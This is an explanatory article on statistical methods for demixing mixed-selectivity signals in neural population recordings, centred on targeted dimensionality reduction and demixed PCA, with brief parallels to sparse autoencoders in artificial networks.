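# Demixing methods for neural populations and their relation to dictionary learning

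## What is mixed selectivity, and what does demixing mean?

Demixing methods are statistical tools for recordings of many neurons at once. They replace the neurons, most of which respond to several things, with a smaller set of signals that should each depend on one thing. Neuroscientists need them because single neurons are hard to interpret in much of the brain. In the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that supports planning and decisions, one neuron's activity can depend on what the animal perceives, what it is about to do and how much of the trial has passed. The tools range from ordinary regression to factorizations of large data tables. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar difficulty and use a related tool, the sparse autoencoder. In both fields, the hard part is finding out whether the signals correspond to anything in the network.

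Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes per second, which experimenters estimate by counting spikes in short time bins or by smoothing the spike train. The count varies between repetitions of the same condition, so experimenters usually repeat each condition many times and average the results. The resulting curve of rate against time, for one neuron in one condition, is the trial-averaged response.

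A data set in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) gives an idea of the scale. Monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. Six possible frequencies for the first vibration and two possible decisions make 12 conditions. With 832 prefrontal neurons, there are nearly ten thousand curves, one for each neuron in each condition. Averaging across trials let the researchers pool neurons from many recording sessions, but it also removed any trial-to-trial variation that the neurons shared.

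The activity of a whole population at one moment can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, where each coordinate is that neuron's firing rate. Over a trial, the point traces a path. A direction in this space represents a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates, and most of the methods here are ways of choosing directions.

### Pure, linear and nonlinear

A neuron has pure selectivity if its activity follows one variable, and mixed selectivity if it responds consistently to several statistically independent ones. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines the mixing as linear if a weighted sum of the variables describes the neuron's activity, and nonlinear otherwise. For example, a neuron that fires only when a certain cue appears in a certain context has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because neither the cue nor the context has any effect alone.

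The difference is easiest to see geometrically. Tye and colleagues take a stimulus with two values and a context with two values, which gives four conditions and so four points. Three purely selective neurons place those points at the corners of a flat rectangle. If a linearly mixed neuron replaces one of the three, the rectangle tilts but stays flat. If a nonlinearly mixed neuron replaces it instead, one corner lifts out of the plane and the points form a tetrahedron. The extra dimension lets a downstream neuron that can only weigh and sum its inputs separate groupings of the four conditions that it could not separate before. It also makes more work for an analyst, because a linear method has to return the combination of stimulus and context as a separate component.

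Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, describe features in real populations as almost always nonlinearly mixed to some degree, in sensory and motor areas as well as in those for decisions. The amount of nonlinear mixing varies between brain areas and with experience. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found more nonlinearly mixed neurons in prefrontal than in parietal cortex during a working memory task. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that selectivity moved over days of training from random nonlinear mixtures towards a simpler, structured pattern. Some papers, including *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, reserve "mixed selectivity"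 for the nonlinear kind, but here the term covers both linear and nonlinear mixing.

### Two neurons, two variables

The linear case is enough to show what demixing is. Let s stand for the stimulus, +1 or −1, and d for the decision, also +1 or −1. Two neurons respond as follows, with rates measured from each neuron's own average, so that a negative number means slower firing than usual:

r₁ = s + d

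r₂ = s − d

Neither neuron is pure. Neuron 1 stands at 2 when both variables are +1, at −2 when both are −1, and at 0 in the two remaining conditions. Those two have opposite stimuli and opposite decisions, so an experimenter who reads a 0 from neuron 1 cannot tell which stimulus the animal felt or which button it chose. Neuron 2 has the same blind spot in the other two conditions. The pair together has none:

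(r₁ + r₂) / 2 = s

(r₁ − r₂) / 2 = d

If we plot the four conditions with one axis per neuron, they lie at (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (−2, 0), the corners of a square rotated by 45°. Rotating the axes by 45° aligns one with the stimulus and the other with the decision. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, reverse this example for artificial networks. They start with two units that each respond to one feature and rotate by 45°, after which both units respond to both features. The feature directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. In such a case, the features appear mixed only because we use individual neurons as the axes.

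Here s and d are the sources, the true signals behind the activity. Demixing means finding the directions that recover them when the two formulas are unknown.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Most of the methods start from the same factorization. Put the recordings in a table X with one row per time point, all conditions stacked one after another, and one column per neuron. Then look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

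X ≈ ZV

With T time points, N neurons and K components, X has size T × N, Z has size T × K and V has size K × N. Each column of Z is one component's time course, and the corresponding row of V holds that component's loadings, which are its weights on each neuron. In the two-neuron example, the columns of Z are s and d, and the rows of V are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Now take any invertible K × K matrix R. Multiply the time courses by R and the loadings by its inverse:

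(ZR)(R⁻¹V) = Z(RR⁻¹)V = ZV

The product is the same, so the error is too, but every component may now be a blend of the old ones. *Generalized Low Rank Models* (Udell, Horn and colleagues, 2014) states this for the least-squares version of the problem, and adds that all the best solutions are related in this way unless the K-th and (K+1)-th strongest directions in the data tie exactly. The data therefore determine the K-dimensional subspace in which the activity lies, but not the axes within it. With ten components, R has 100 free entries. Ten of those degrees of freedom only rescale the components, which is harmless, and the other 90 change how the components are mixed.

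In the two-neuron example, if R equals V, then ZR is X itself and R⁻¹V is the identity matrix. The "components" are then just neuron 1 and neuron 2, which fit the data perfectly but are still mixed.

Longer recordings do not help, because the identity holds at every time point. Testing on held-out data does not help either. In *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, Zimnik, An and colleagues used recordings from the motor cortex of reaching monkeys to compare a weighted form of principal component analysis with their own sparse component analysis, which favours components that are active for only part of the time. The components looked quite different, but the two methods explained virtually the same share of the variance and predicted held-out neurons in held-out conditions equally well, so reconstruction accuracy could not have been used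 to choose between them.

### What principal component analysis does about it

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to get a single answer. It minimizes the summed squared difference between X and ZV, and fixes R by convention. The first component lies along the direction in which the points have the most variance, and each later component lies along the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If no two components have the same variance, they are unique except for their signs.

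This rule doesn't refer to sources, so whether PCA finds them depends on how strong the signals happen to be and whether they are correlated. In the two-neuron example, if stimulus and decision vary independently and the stimulus signal is stronger, the points spread most along the direction in which both neurons rise together. PCA then correctly returns s first and d second. If the two signals are independent but equally strong, the points spread equally in all directions. Every pair of perpendicular axes then fits equally well, and in real data noise would determine which pair PCA returns. If the signals are equally strong but correlated, as they would be over single trials if the animal pressed one button more often after one of the stimuli, r₁ has more variance than r₂ and the two rates are uncorrelated. PCA then returns r₁ and r₂, the original mixed neurons.

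Requiring orthogonal loadings also prevents a method from recovering true loadings that aren't orthogonal. If the second neuron had been r₂ = s, the stimulus would have loadings (1, 1) and the decision (1, 0). These are 45° apart, so orthogonal loadings can match at most one of them.

In the vibration experiment, the first six principal components captured 69% of the variance, and several of them still varied with both stimulus and decision. Kobak and colleagues attribute this to PCA's objective, which does not include the task variables. Zimnik and colleagues measured the mixing in their reaching data. They first used the known timing of the task to obtain reference components for three processes (preparing a movement, executing it and holding a posture). Then they measured how well the reference components of a single process could reproduce each PCA component. The average R² was 0.79,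 compared with 0.72 for randomly rotated PCA components, so PCA's components were only slightly less mixed than a random rotation of them. This score assumes that the three-way division is correct. Musacchio (2026), in *Sparse component analysis*, did not need that assumption because the paper used a small simulation with two known, partly overlapping sources. PCA components correlated with the sources at about 0.63 on average. Rotating the components within the same plane raised the average to about 0.85 without changing the fit.

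### What the other methods add

Something besides the fit has to single out R, and the methods differ mainly in where they get it.

One way to demix is to use labels. The experimenter knows the stimulus and which button the animal pressed, and can average over decisions to isolate what varies with the stimulus, or regress each neuron's rate on both. Regression, targeted dimensionality reduction (which builds population axes from regression coefficients) and demixed PCA all use labels, so they can separate only what someone has labelled. When Zimnik and colleagues applied demixed PCA to the reaching data with reach direction as the label, the components were strongly tuned to direction but still mixed preparation, execution and posture. They do not consider this a fault of the method, and they are right. "Demixed" can mean that a component depends on one task variable or that it reflects one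 underlying source, and a component can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

A third data index can also provide the information needed to separate the signals. Tensor component analysis keeps individual trials instead of averaging over them, so the data form a block indexed by neuron, time and trial. Each component has a set of neuron loadings, a time course within the trial and a strength on each trial. Suppose that in the two-neuron example the stimulus signal grows over the session while the decision signal fades. A component that blends the two would need two different strengths on the same trial, but each component has only one. Rotating the components, which did not affect the fit to the flat table, therefore makes the fit worse. Uniqueness theorems state how much variation of this kind is enough to determine the components.

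The remaining methods constrain the components themselves. Sparsity works when sources are active at different times, because any rotation would then make several components active when one would be enough. Independent component analysis looks for statistically independent components. Nonnegative matrix factorization allows no negative entries in Z and V. *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* (Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues, 2025) presents deconvolutional unrolled neural learning (DUNL), which uses a sparse deconvolutional network to explain the activity of single neurons on single trials.

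A constraint is an assumption about the sources, and it can be false. In the two-neuron example, the decision has a loading of −1 on the second neuron, so a nonnegative factorization cannot return s and d. If stimulus and decision are correlated, a method that requires independent sources will not return them either.

| Method | Kind of added information | What narrows the choice |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | None; a convention | Perpendicular loadings, ordered by variance |
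| Regression, targeted dimensionality reduction | Labels | Dependence of each neuron's rate on the task variables |
| Demixed PCA | Labels | Averages over task conditions |
| Tensor component analysis | Third data index | One strength per component per trial |
| Sparse component analysis | Constraint | Activity sparse in time, loadings close to perpendicular |
| Independent component analysis | Constraint | Statistical independence |
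| Nonnegative matrix factorization | Constraint | No negative entries |
| DUNL | Constraint | Sparse events with recurring response shapes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Constraint | Few active components out of very many |

### The same problem in artificial networks

Single units in artificial networks also respond to seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) treats it as the counterpart of mixed selectivity. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions in activation space have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activations through a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time.

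The reconstruction again has the form X ≈ ZV, with activations in place of firing rates and inputs in place of time points, and a good fit again does not show that the components are the true ones. But the two-neuron example has no superposition, because two signals fit into two dimensions at right angles. With more components than dimensions, many different Z reproduce X even when V is known exactly, so sparsity has to select the components' activity as well as their directions.

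## How does regression on task variables separate signals?

Regression is the most direct way to use labels. For each neuron, it estimates how much the firing rate changes when one task variable changes and the others stay fixed. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) combined these single-neuron estimates into directions in the activity space of the whole population, and called the procedure targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR).

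Two macaques, A and F, watched a patch of moving red and green dots and looked at one of two targets to report either the dots' main direction of motion or their main colour, depending on a cue given on each trial. Both signals were present on every trial and varied randomly in strength, so the irrelevant one was a distraction. The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, each of which pools the spikes of several neighbouring neurons, from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex involved in eye movements. Most of these units were recorded in separate sessions. Single neurons typically responded to several of the four variables (choice, motion, colour and context), and they formed a continuum rather than distinct classes.

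### From single neurons to population axes

TDR starts with an ordinary regression. For unit i, at time t within trial k:

rᵢ(t, k) = βᵢ,choice(t) · choice(k) + βᵢ,motion(t) · motion(k) + βᵢ,colour(t) · colour(k) + βᵢ,context(t) · context(k) + βᵢ,₀(t)

Choice and context each take two values, while motion and colour have both a sign and a strength. The last term captures condition-independent activity, the part of the response that follows the same course in every condition. At any one moment, the motion coefficients of all the units form a vector with one entry per unit. This vector is a direction in the population space that describes how activity changes when the motion gets stronger.

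Three further steps turn these vectors into axes.

1. Denoise. Project each coefficient vector onto the first 12 principal components of the trial-averaged responses and discard the rest. This assumes that the task signals lie in high-variance directions, and a weak signal outside them would be lost.
2. Choose a time. There is still one vector per variable per time point. TDR keeps the longest, from the moment when the variable affects the population most.
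3. Orthogonalize. Keep the choice vector as it is, subtract from the motion vector whatever lies along choice, and continue in the same way with colour and context.

Projecting the population activity onto each axis then gives one time course per variable and condition.

The third step, orthogonalization, removes earlier signals from what is read along later axes, but it doesn't remove later signals from what is read along earlier axes. Suppose that in the two-neuron example r₁ = s + d and r₂ = s, so the stimulus has loadings (1, 1) and the decision has loadings (1, 0). If the decision comes first, its axis is (1, 0) and the stimulus axis becomes (0, 1). Reading along the stimulus axis gives r₂, which contains only the stimulus, but reading along the decision axis gives r₁, which is still s + d. The weights that would isolate the decision are (1, −1), which differ from its loadings. Demixed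 PCA allows for this difference by using separate axes for reading a signal out and for reconstructing the activity.

### The irrelevant signal in prefrontal cortex

Activity moved steadily along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices. It also made arcs along the motion and colour axes, which were larger for stronger evidence and returned towards the choice axis by the time the dots disappeared.

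Surprisingly, the arcs were almost as large when the signal was irrelevant. Strong motion on colour trials deflected the population further than moderate motion did on motion trials, although only the moderate motion had much effect on the monkey's choice. This was hard to reconcile with the common view that attention filters out irrelevant input before it reaches prefrontal cortex. The axes also kept nearly the same direction in both contexts, which was evidence against models where either the input axis or the choice axis turns with the context. Mante and colleagues concluded that prefrontal cortex itself selects the relevant input, and they trained a recurrent network to show how it could do so.

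The trajectories were reliable, with those from one half of the trials explaining 94% of the variance in those from the other half. The interpretation is less secure for colour in monkey F, where the colour coefficients correlated strongly with the choice coefficients across units. As a result, the colour axis explained little variance once the choice direction had been subtracted, and the researchers said they could neither accept nor reject early filtering in that case.

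Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted dynamical models to prefrontal responses during context-dependent integration and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. One changes the recurrent dynamics with context, and the other subtly changes the inputs. The 2013 paper had reported a modest reduction in the irrelevant inputs but described it as too small to explain the behaviour. The evidence that the irrelevant signal arrives still looks solid, but the axes alone do not show where selection happens.

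### Several dimensions per variable

An axis estimated from a single moment can miss information at other times. If the population represents motion with one pattern at first and another later, the signal along the first axis shrinks even though the population still carries the information.

Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, reanalysed the same recordings with a method that allows for this, model-based TDR. They kept the regression but put all the coefficients for variable p into a matrix Bₚ, with one row per neuron and one column per time point, and required it to factorize:

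Bₚ = WₚSₚ

The columns of Wₚ are population patterns, and the rows of Sₚ are their time courses. The number of patterns, rₚ, is the dimensionality of the encoding. TDR in effect fixes rₚ at one, whereas Aoi and colleagues added dimensions one at a time using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. Their model gives each neuron its own noise level and does not force the patterns of different variables to be orthogonal. *Model-based targeted dimensionality reduction for neuronal population data* justifies an explicit probabilistic model on the grounds that some steps of the earlier targeted methods, which lacked one, were ad hoc.

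Every variable needed at least two dimensions, and at least three in monkey A. For motion and colour, activity first moved out along one axis, close to the one TDR had found, and then rotated into other dimensions, where the stimulus information persisted. On this newer account, the signals faded only along the first axis. Mante and colleagues had taken the fading as a sign that sensory input weakens after the decision.

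The 2013 paper checked for a changing code by re-estimating the motion, colour and context axes at every time point. These axes explained a similar amount of variance to the fixed axes, with a similar time course, which is hard to reconcile with the later result. But Aoi and colleagues compared the two methods directly on held-out trials and found stronger encoding with the multidimensional version at nearly all times, so their result probably deserves more weight.

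The role of the extra dimensions is less clear. In both monkeys, the choice could be decoded nearly as accurately from the early choice axis alone as from the full set, and Aoi and colleagues say they do not know what the later choice axes are for. The number of dimensions may also depend on the data set, since monkey F's data had fewer units and a smaller sample, and fewer dimensions were found in them. Monkey F's colour trajectories also showed no obvious rotation.

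### Regression and PCA on the vibration task

Kobak and colleagues applied TDR to the vibration-discrimination recordings. They regressed each neuron's firing rate on the first vibration's frequency at 0.25 seconds, while the monkey felt it, and on the decision at 3.75 seconds, during the second vibration. The stimulus and decision components explained 22% of the variance, compared with 69% for the first six principal components.

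Those figures are weak evidence about which method separates signals better, partly because they compare two components with six. More importantly, most of the variance is the same in every condition. Condition-independent activity made up 65–90% of the signal variance across the four data sets in the paper. PCA's explained variance includes this activity, whereas TDR isn't designed to capture it. When Mante and colleagues counted only the differences between conditions in the motion and colour recordings, the four task axes explained more variance than the principal components at many time points.

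The low figure does matter for reconstruction, because two TDR components are not enough to recover the original responses, and a model of only those two would miss most of the activity. PCA avoids that problem but leaves the two variables mixed. TDR's components were not fully separated either, since the stimulus component still contained decision-related activity and vice versa.

### Bias from correlated or missing labels

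Suppose that stimulus and decision agree on six of eight trials in the original example, where r₁ = s + d and r₂ = s − d.

| Stimulus s | Decision d | Trials | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

An analyst who has only the stimulus label regresses each rate on s. Neuron 1 averages 1.5 when s = +1 and −1.5 when s = −1, so its coefficient is 1.5. For neuron 2 the coefficient is 0.5. The estimated stimulus axis is (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), a tilt of about 27° towards the decision. Reading along it gives

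1.5r₁ + 0.5r₂ = 2s + d

which is a mixture, although the label on the plot would be "stimulus". More trials in the same proportions would give the same answer.

Adding the decision as a second regressor solves the problem here. The regression returns exactly (1, 1) and (1, −1) because the response is a sum of the two variables. With noise, correlated labels still make the coefficients less precise, multiplying their variance by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the labels. This factor is 1.33 in the table, where ρ = 0.5, and about 10 at ρ = 0.95. At ρ = 1, the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, so no regression can recover them separately.

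The vibration data contain a case of this last kind. Kobak and colleagues used only correct trials, so the monkey's decision always matched which vibration was faster. The "decision" component could therefore reflect the comparison of the two vibrations, the choice of button, or both. Error trials could separate the comparison from the choice, but the monkeys made errors on only 6% of trials.

Unequal trial counts alone can also create structure. In a toy example from the same paper, two neurons have zero correlation when each of the four conditions has ten trials. The correlation rises to 0.8 when two of the conditions have 100 trials instead. Weighting the conditions equally removes the effect, provided that every condition occurs and is labelled.

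A variable that nobody has labelled, such as arousal or a small movement, is harder to handle. If it correlates with the stimulus, it tilts the stimulus axis just as the missing decision did. Otherwise the axis is right on average, but the variable can still contaminate the reading. For example, if a third signal u adds to neuron 1 alone, reading along the correct stimulus axis (1, 1) gives 2s + u.

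Mante and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their trained network, where they knew the true input directions. On colour trials, the regression vector for motion closely matched the true motion input, but on motion trials it had a large component along the choice axis. A plausible reason is that the network was accumulating motion evidence. A choice label with two values cannot describe a running total that grows faster when the motion is stronger, so the regression assigns what choice leaves unexplained to motion. Orthogonalizing against choice is a sensible fix here, but it requires knowing which variable is contaminating which.

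### What labels make testable

The argument for using labels is that they commit the analyst to a hypothesis that can be tested on held-out trials, such as that motion strength changes the population's activity along a stable direction. Aoi and colleagues tested their model this way, and for some neurons it explained more than 90% of the variance in held-out average responses. Analysts can also compare different sets of labels. Because some neurons responded more strongly to one direction than to its opposite, Aoi and colleagues added the absolute strengths of motion and colour, which improved the Akaike score in both monkeys.

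Testing on held-out trials does not expose the bias in the table, though. If the new trials have the same correlation between stimulus and decision, the biased coefficient of 1.5 predicts neuron 1 better than the true coefficient of 1, with a mean squared error of 0.75 instead of 1. A useful test has to change the correlation, for example by using trials on which the animal erred.

Aoi and colleagues examined error trials. For monkey A at the weakest stimulus strengths, the decoded context was correct on average but the decoded stimulus had the wrong sign, which suggests that the animal had misperceived the dots rather than forgotten the context. Distinguishing these explanations requires labelled axes. It also requires a clean separation of stimulus from choice, because a stimulus estimate that had absorbed some of the choice signal would also have the wrong sign on error trials.

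Task labels work best for comparisons where a shared bias matters less. *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices* used the same stimulus and choice axes in three brain areas. Visual cortex mainly encoded the stimulus, frontal motor cortex mainly encoded the choice, and parietal cortex encoded a mixture of the two. This largely matched a separate analysis of single neurons.

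Finding an axis by its correlation with task variables does not establish that the brain uses the signal along it, an objection that *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* makes to every such method. Activity that isn't assigned to a task variable may also matter. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* examined recordings from mice that heard a tone and, after a 1.2-second delay, licked left or right. It defined axes for the tone, the choice and the response, and attributed the course of the decision to dynamics outside them.

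## How does demixed principal component analysis work, and what did it find?

Kobak and colleagues put demixed PCA (dPCA) into its current form. Like targeted dimensionality reduction, it finds axes labelled by variable. It returns several components per variable, each meant to depend on that variable alone, and together they should reconstruct the recordings almost as well as PCA does. The method first splits the activity into parts by averaging and then finds axes for each part by regression.

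### Splitting the activity by averaging

Suppose that, at one moment of a trial in a task with two stimuli and two decisions, a neuron has the following trial-averaged firing rates, in spikes per second.

| | Left | Right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus A | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Stimulus B | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Mean | 14 | 8 | 11 |

The mean over all four conditions is 11. If the neuron averages 9 over the whole trial, its condition-independent part at this moment is 11 − 9 = 2. The stimulus part is each row mean minus 11, which gives +4 for stimulus A and −4 for stimulus B. The decision part is each column mean minus 11, which gives +3 for left and −3 for right.

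For stimulus A and a left decision, these parts predict 11 + 4 + 3 = 18, but the rate in the table is 20. The missing 2 is the interaction, which is +2 for A-left and B-right and −2 for the other two conditions. The difference between a single trial and its condition's average is noise, so an A-left trial with a rate of 23 has a noise part of +3.

Doing this for every neuron at every time point splits the whole data set:

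X = X(time) + X(stimulus) + X(decision) + X(interaction) + X(noise)

Here X has one row per neuron, so it is the transpose of the table used for PCA earlier. If all conditions have equal weight, the parts of X are uncorrelated and their variances add up. The four rates in the example have a variance of 29, with 16 from the stimulus, 9 from the decision and 4 from the interaction. This is the analysis of variance, except that dPCA doesn't separate a constant stimulus effect from one that varies over the trial, because Kobak and colleagues expected every component to vary with time.

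### From the parts to the axes

The stimulus part can't serve as a readout, because computing it requires knowing which stimulus came on which trial. A useful component has to be a weighted sum of the raw firing rates. Running PCA on the stimulus part and projecting the raw activity onto the resulting axes would give such sums, but they could also contain time and decision signals.

dPCA therefore looks for weights that turn the raw activity X into something close to the part of interest. Write Xᵩ for any one of the first four parts. For each of them, dPCA minimizes

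Lᵩ = ‖Xᵩ − FᵩDᵩX‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The rows of Dᵩ are the decoder axes, which read components out of the activity, and the columns of Fᵩ are the encoder axes, which write them back. Since the parts are uncorrelated, the error splits in two:

Lᵩ = ‖Xᵩ − FᵩDᵩXᵩ‖² + ‖FᵩDᵩ(X − Xᵩ)‖²

For the stimulus, the left-hand term measures how much of the stimulus part the components miss, and the right-hand term measures how much of everything else, including noise, they capture.

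If FᵩDᵩ could be any matrix, this would be ordinary regression. Allowing only q components makes it reduced-rank regression, which has an exact solution:

1. Regress the part on the raw activity, which gives A = XᵩXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.
2. Run PCA on the predictions AX and put the q leading directions into the columns of a matrix U.
3. Set Fᵩ = U and Dᵩ = UᵀA.

There is no iterative search that could get stuck, and asking for more components doesn't change the ones already found.

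The example in which orthogonalized regression axes failed, with r₁ = s + d and r₂ = s, shows why reading and writing need separate axes. The target for the decision has d in its first row and zeros in its second. If s and d are independent and there is no noise, step 1 gives a matrix A with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The predictions vary only along (1, 0), so that is the encoder axis, and the decoder axis is (1, −1). Reading along the decoder gives r₁ − r₂ = d, and writing d back along the encoder puts it into neuron 1 alone. Reading along the encoder instead would give s + d, and writing along the decoder would give neuron 2 a decision signal that it doesn't have.

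Noise makes the demixing imperfect. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each neuron changes the decision decoder from (1, −1) to (2, −1), so its output becomes s + 2d plus noise. Some of the stimulus signal remains because subtracting more of neuron 2 would add more noise variance than the stimulus variance it removes.

A ridge penalty has the same effect as adding independent noise to every neuron. It adds μ‖FᵩDᵩ‖² to the error, which replaces XXᵀ with XXᵀ + μI in step 1. The penalty is meant to stop a small sample from producing large, unreliable weights. Kobak and colleagues chose μ by testing on held-out trials and found that it hardly mattered, presumably because their formula already included each neuron's own noise variance.

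The labels remove only some of the ambiguity described for PCA. They separate the stimulus from the decision, but three stimulus components can still be mixed with one another without changing the product FᵩDᵩ. dPCA picks one solution by convention, making the encoder axes perpendicular and ordering them by variance. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a variable's later components hard to interpret.

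Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard classification method, is similar to dPCA, but it reconstructs which stimulus was present, whereas dPCA reconstructs the average activity for that stimulus. In principle, two stimuli that evoke similar activity stay close together in a dPCA component, while LDA may separate them. But an LDA built on the same split gave very similar components in all the data that Kobak and colleagues tried.

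### Four data sets

Demixed principal component analysis was tested on four data sets, two from monkey prefrontal cortex and two from rat orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that responds strongly to reward. The first monkey data set came from the vibration task. In the second, a monkey saw a square at one of eight locations, then another square at the same or the opposite location, and reported whether they matched. The rats smelled an odour and went to a left or right port for water. In the last data set, the odours were mixtures, some hard to classify.

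| Task | Neurons | Conditions | Main signals apart from condition-independent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration comparison | 832, from 2 monkeys | 12 | Remembered frequency; decision |
| Location matching | 956, from 2 monkeys | 10 | Locations of the squares; match or non-match |
| Odour discrimination | 437, from 5 rats | 4 | Reward, then decision, then odour |
| Odour categorization | 214, from 3 rats | 8 | Reward; confidence before the reward |

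In every data set, dPCA captured almost as much variance as PCA with the same number of components. Kobak and colleagues measured demixing as the largest share of a component's variance that came from any one of the four parts, so 1 is perfect and 0.25 is the minimum. In the vibration data, this share averaged 0.55 for individual neurons, 0.76 for the first 15 principal components and 0.98 for the first 15 dPCA components. PCA does not use the labels, so it was bound to score lower. dPCA's small loss of variance is more informative, because the method does not guarantee it.

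Kobak and colleagues point out that analyses usually leave out condition-independent activity, although it accounts for most of the signal variance in all four data sets. Part of this activity is probably a general rise in firing during certain periods, such as when a stimulus is present. They also suggest, more speculatively, that some of it is driven by breathing, pupil size or body movements that vary in time with the task. If so, the condition-independent components contain several unlabelled sources, and dPCA cannot separate them.

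#### Angles between components

*Demixed Principal Component Analysis*, published by Brendel, Romo and Machens in 2011, presented an earlier version of dPCA. This version used the same split into averages but required all axes to be perpendicular, which left open whether the axes of different variables actually are. It also meant that the same axis had to serve for reading and writing. The 2011 version's components captured about as much variance as the later version's but were less well demixed, with an average score of 0.95 in the vibration data. In the location-matching data, the 2011 version found no decision components.

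Even without the requirement that axes be perpendicular, most were close to it. Across the four data sets, 38 of the 277 pairs of encoder axes for different variables (14%) deviated significantly from a right angle. Excluding the condition-independent axes, 8 of 53 pairs did. A significant deviation means that neurons that load strongly on one component also tend to load strongly on the other, with the same or opposite sign.

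With 832 neurons, an angle of about 83° already differs significantly from a right angle, so a significant pair may be only slightly off perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 832 dimensions are also almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. We should therefore expect near-right angles if the loadings for stimulus and decision are unrelated, and such angles do not show that the brain arranges its signals to keep them apart.

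#### One cluster of neurons

The encoder axes also show how the signals are distributed over the neurons. Kobak and colleagues found that the loadings for each component formed a single peak centred on zero. If some neurons specialized in the stimulus and others in the decision, most neurons would have loadings near zero on the stimulus components and a separate group would have large ones. They also described each neuron by its loadings on the first 15 components and applied a clustering algorithm that detects separate regions of high density. It found one cluster in each of the four data sets, and they report that a second clustering method gave similar results.

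On this evidence, each neuron seems to mix the components at random. The result is stronger evidence against large, well-separated groups of neurons than against small or overlapping ones, which would be hard to detect among a few hundred points in 15 dimensions. Specialized groups could have helped with demixing, because their loadings would have indicated a natural set of axes without any labels.

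### How the researchers checked the components

A component can look tuned in the data used to find it even if it is mostly noise, so Kobak and colleagues tested each decoder axis as a classifier. They set aside one trial per neuron in each condition and ran dPCA on the averages of the remaining trials. At each time point, they then assigned each held-out trial to the condition whose average was closest along the axis. They repeated this for 100 such splits, then ran the whole procedure on 100 copies of the data with the condition labels shuffled across trials. They counted a component as tuned only during periods of at least a tenth of a second in which its accuracy was higher than in all 100 shuffled copies.

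The components passed the decoding test for long stretches of the trial. In the location-matching task, the decision components distinguished match from non-match on 75% of single trials after the second square appeared, about as well as the best earlier decoder. Because the neurons were recorded in different sessions, each test trial combined trials from different days, so the accuracy doesn't account for any noise that neurons share. Passing the test shows that a signal is present and that a weighted sum can read it out, but not that the component corresponds to one source, since a blend of two stimulus signals would also pass.

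The components also matched earlier findings. In the vibration data, they included a memory of the first frequency that lasted through the delay and activity that ramped up towards the second vibration. In the odour-mixture data, one component separated correct from incorrect choices before the rat could know the outcome, and it varied with the difficulty of the mixture as a confidence signal should. The earlier findings came from the same recordings, so the agreement shows that dPCA preserves known effects but doesn't independently confirm them.

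Recordings made before the monkeys learned the location-matching task were the closest thing to a negative control. The animals saw the same two squares but had nothing to decide. dPCA again found the leading stimulus and interaction components, but no decision or memory components. This is a good test because a method that produced decision or memory components from the labels alone would have produced them here too. The paper mentions this result but does not show the data.

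### Where dPCA fails or misleads

dPCA needs discrete labels, and every combination of them has to occur. It makes no assumption about how firing depends on the variables, so it has no way to fill in an empty cell of the table. Rats almost never misjudged the pure odours, for example, and Kobak and colleagues had to leave those trials out of the mixture analysis because the error conditions were missing. The time axis has to match across conditions as well. Since the rats set their own pace, the researchers stretched each trial to align its events. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) met the same constraint when it applied dPCA to language-model embeddings of spoken stories. It cut each story into ten equal time bins and excluded speakers who had produced fewer than ten utterances in any condition.

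For more complex experimental designs, a regression model is usually the better choice. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review, recommends model-based methods when choices, trial history or continuous behaviour must be analysed together. Kobak and colleagues suggest a hybrid that uses a linear model of each neuron to fill in missing conditions and then runs dPCA.

The method also needed at least about 100 neurons for satisfactory demixing in the four data sets, and more variables would require more neurons, because the number of interaction terms grows exponentially. Even in a large recording, the signals may not be separable. If r₁ and r₂ were both s + d, the two signals would have identical loadings and no weighted sum could separate them. Successful linear demixing is therefore a finding about the data. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014) stress in *Demixed principal component analysis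 of population activity in higher cortical areas*, an earlier version of the work, that nothing guarantees it in advance.

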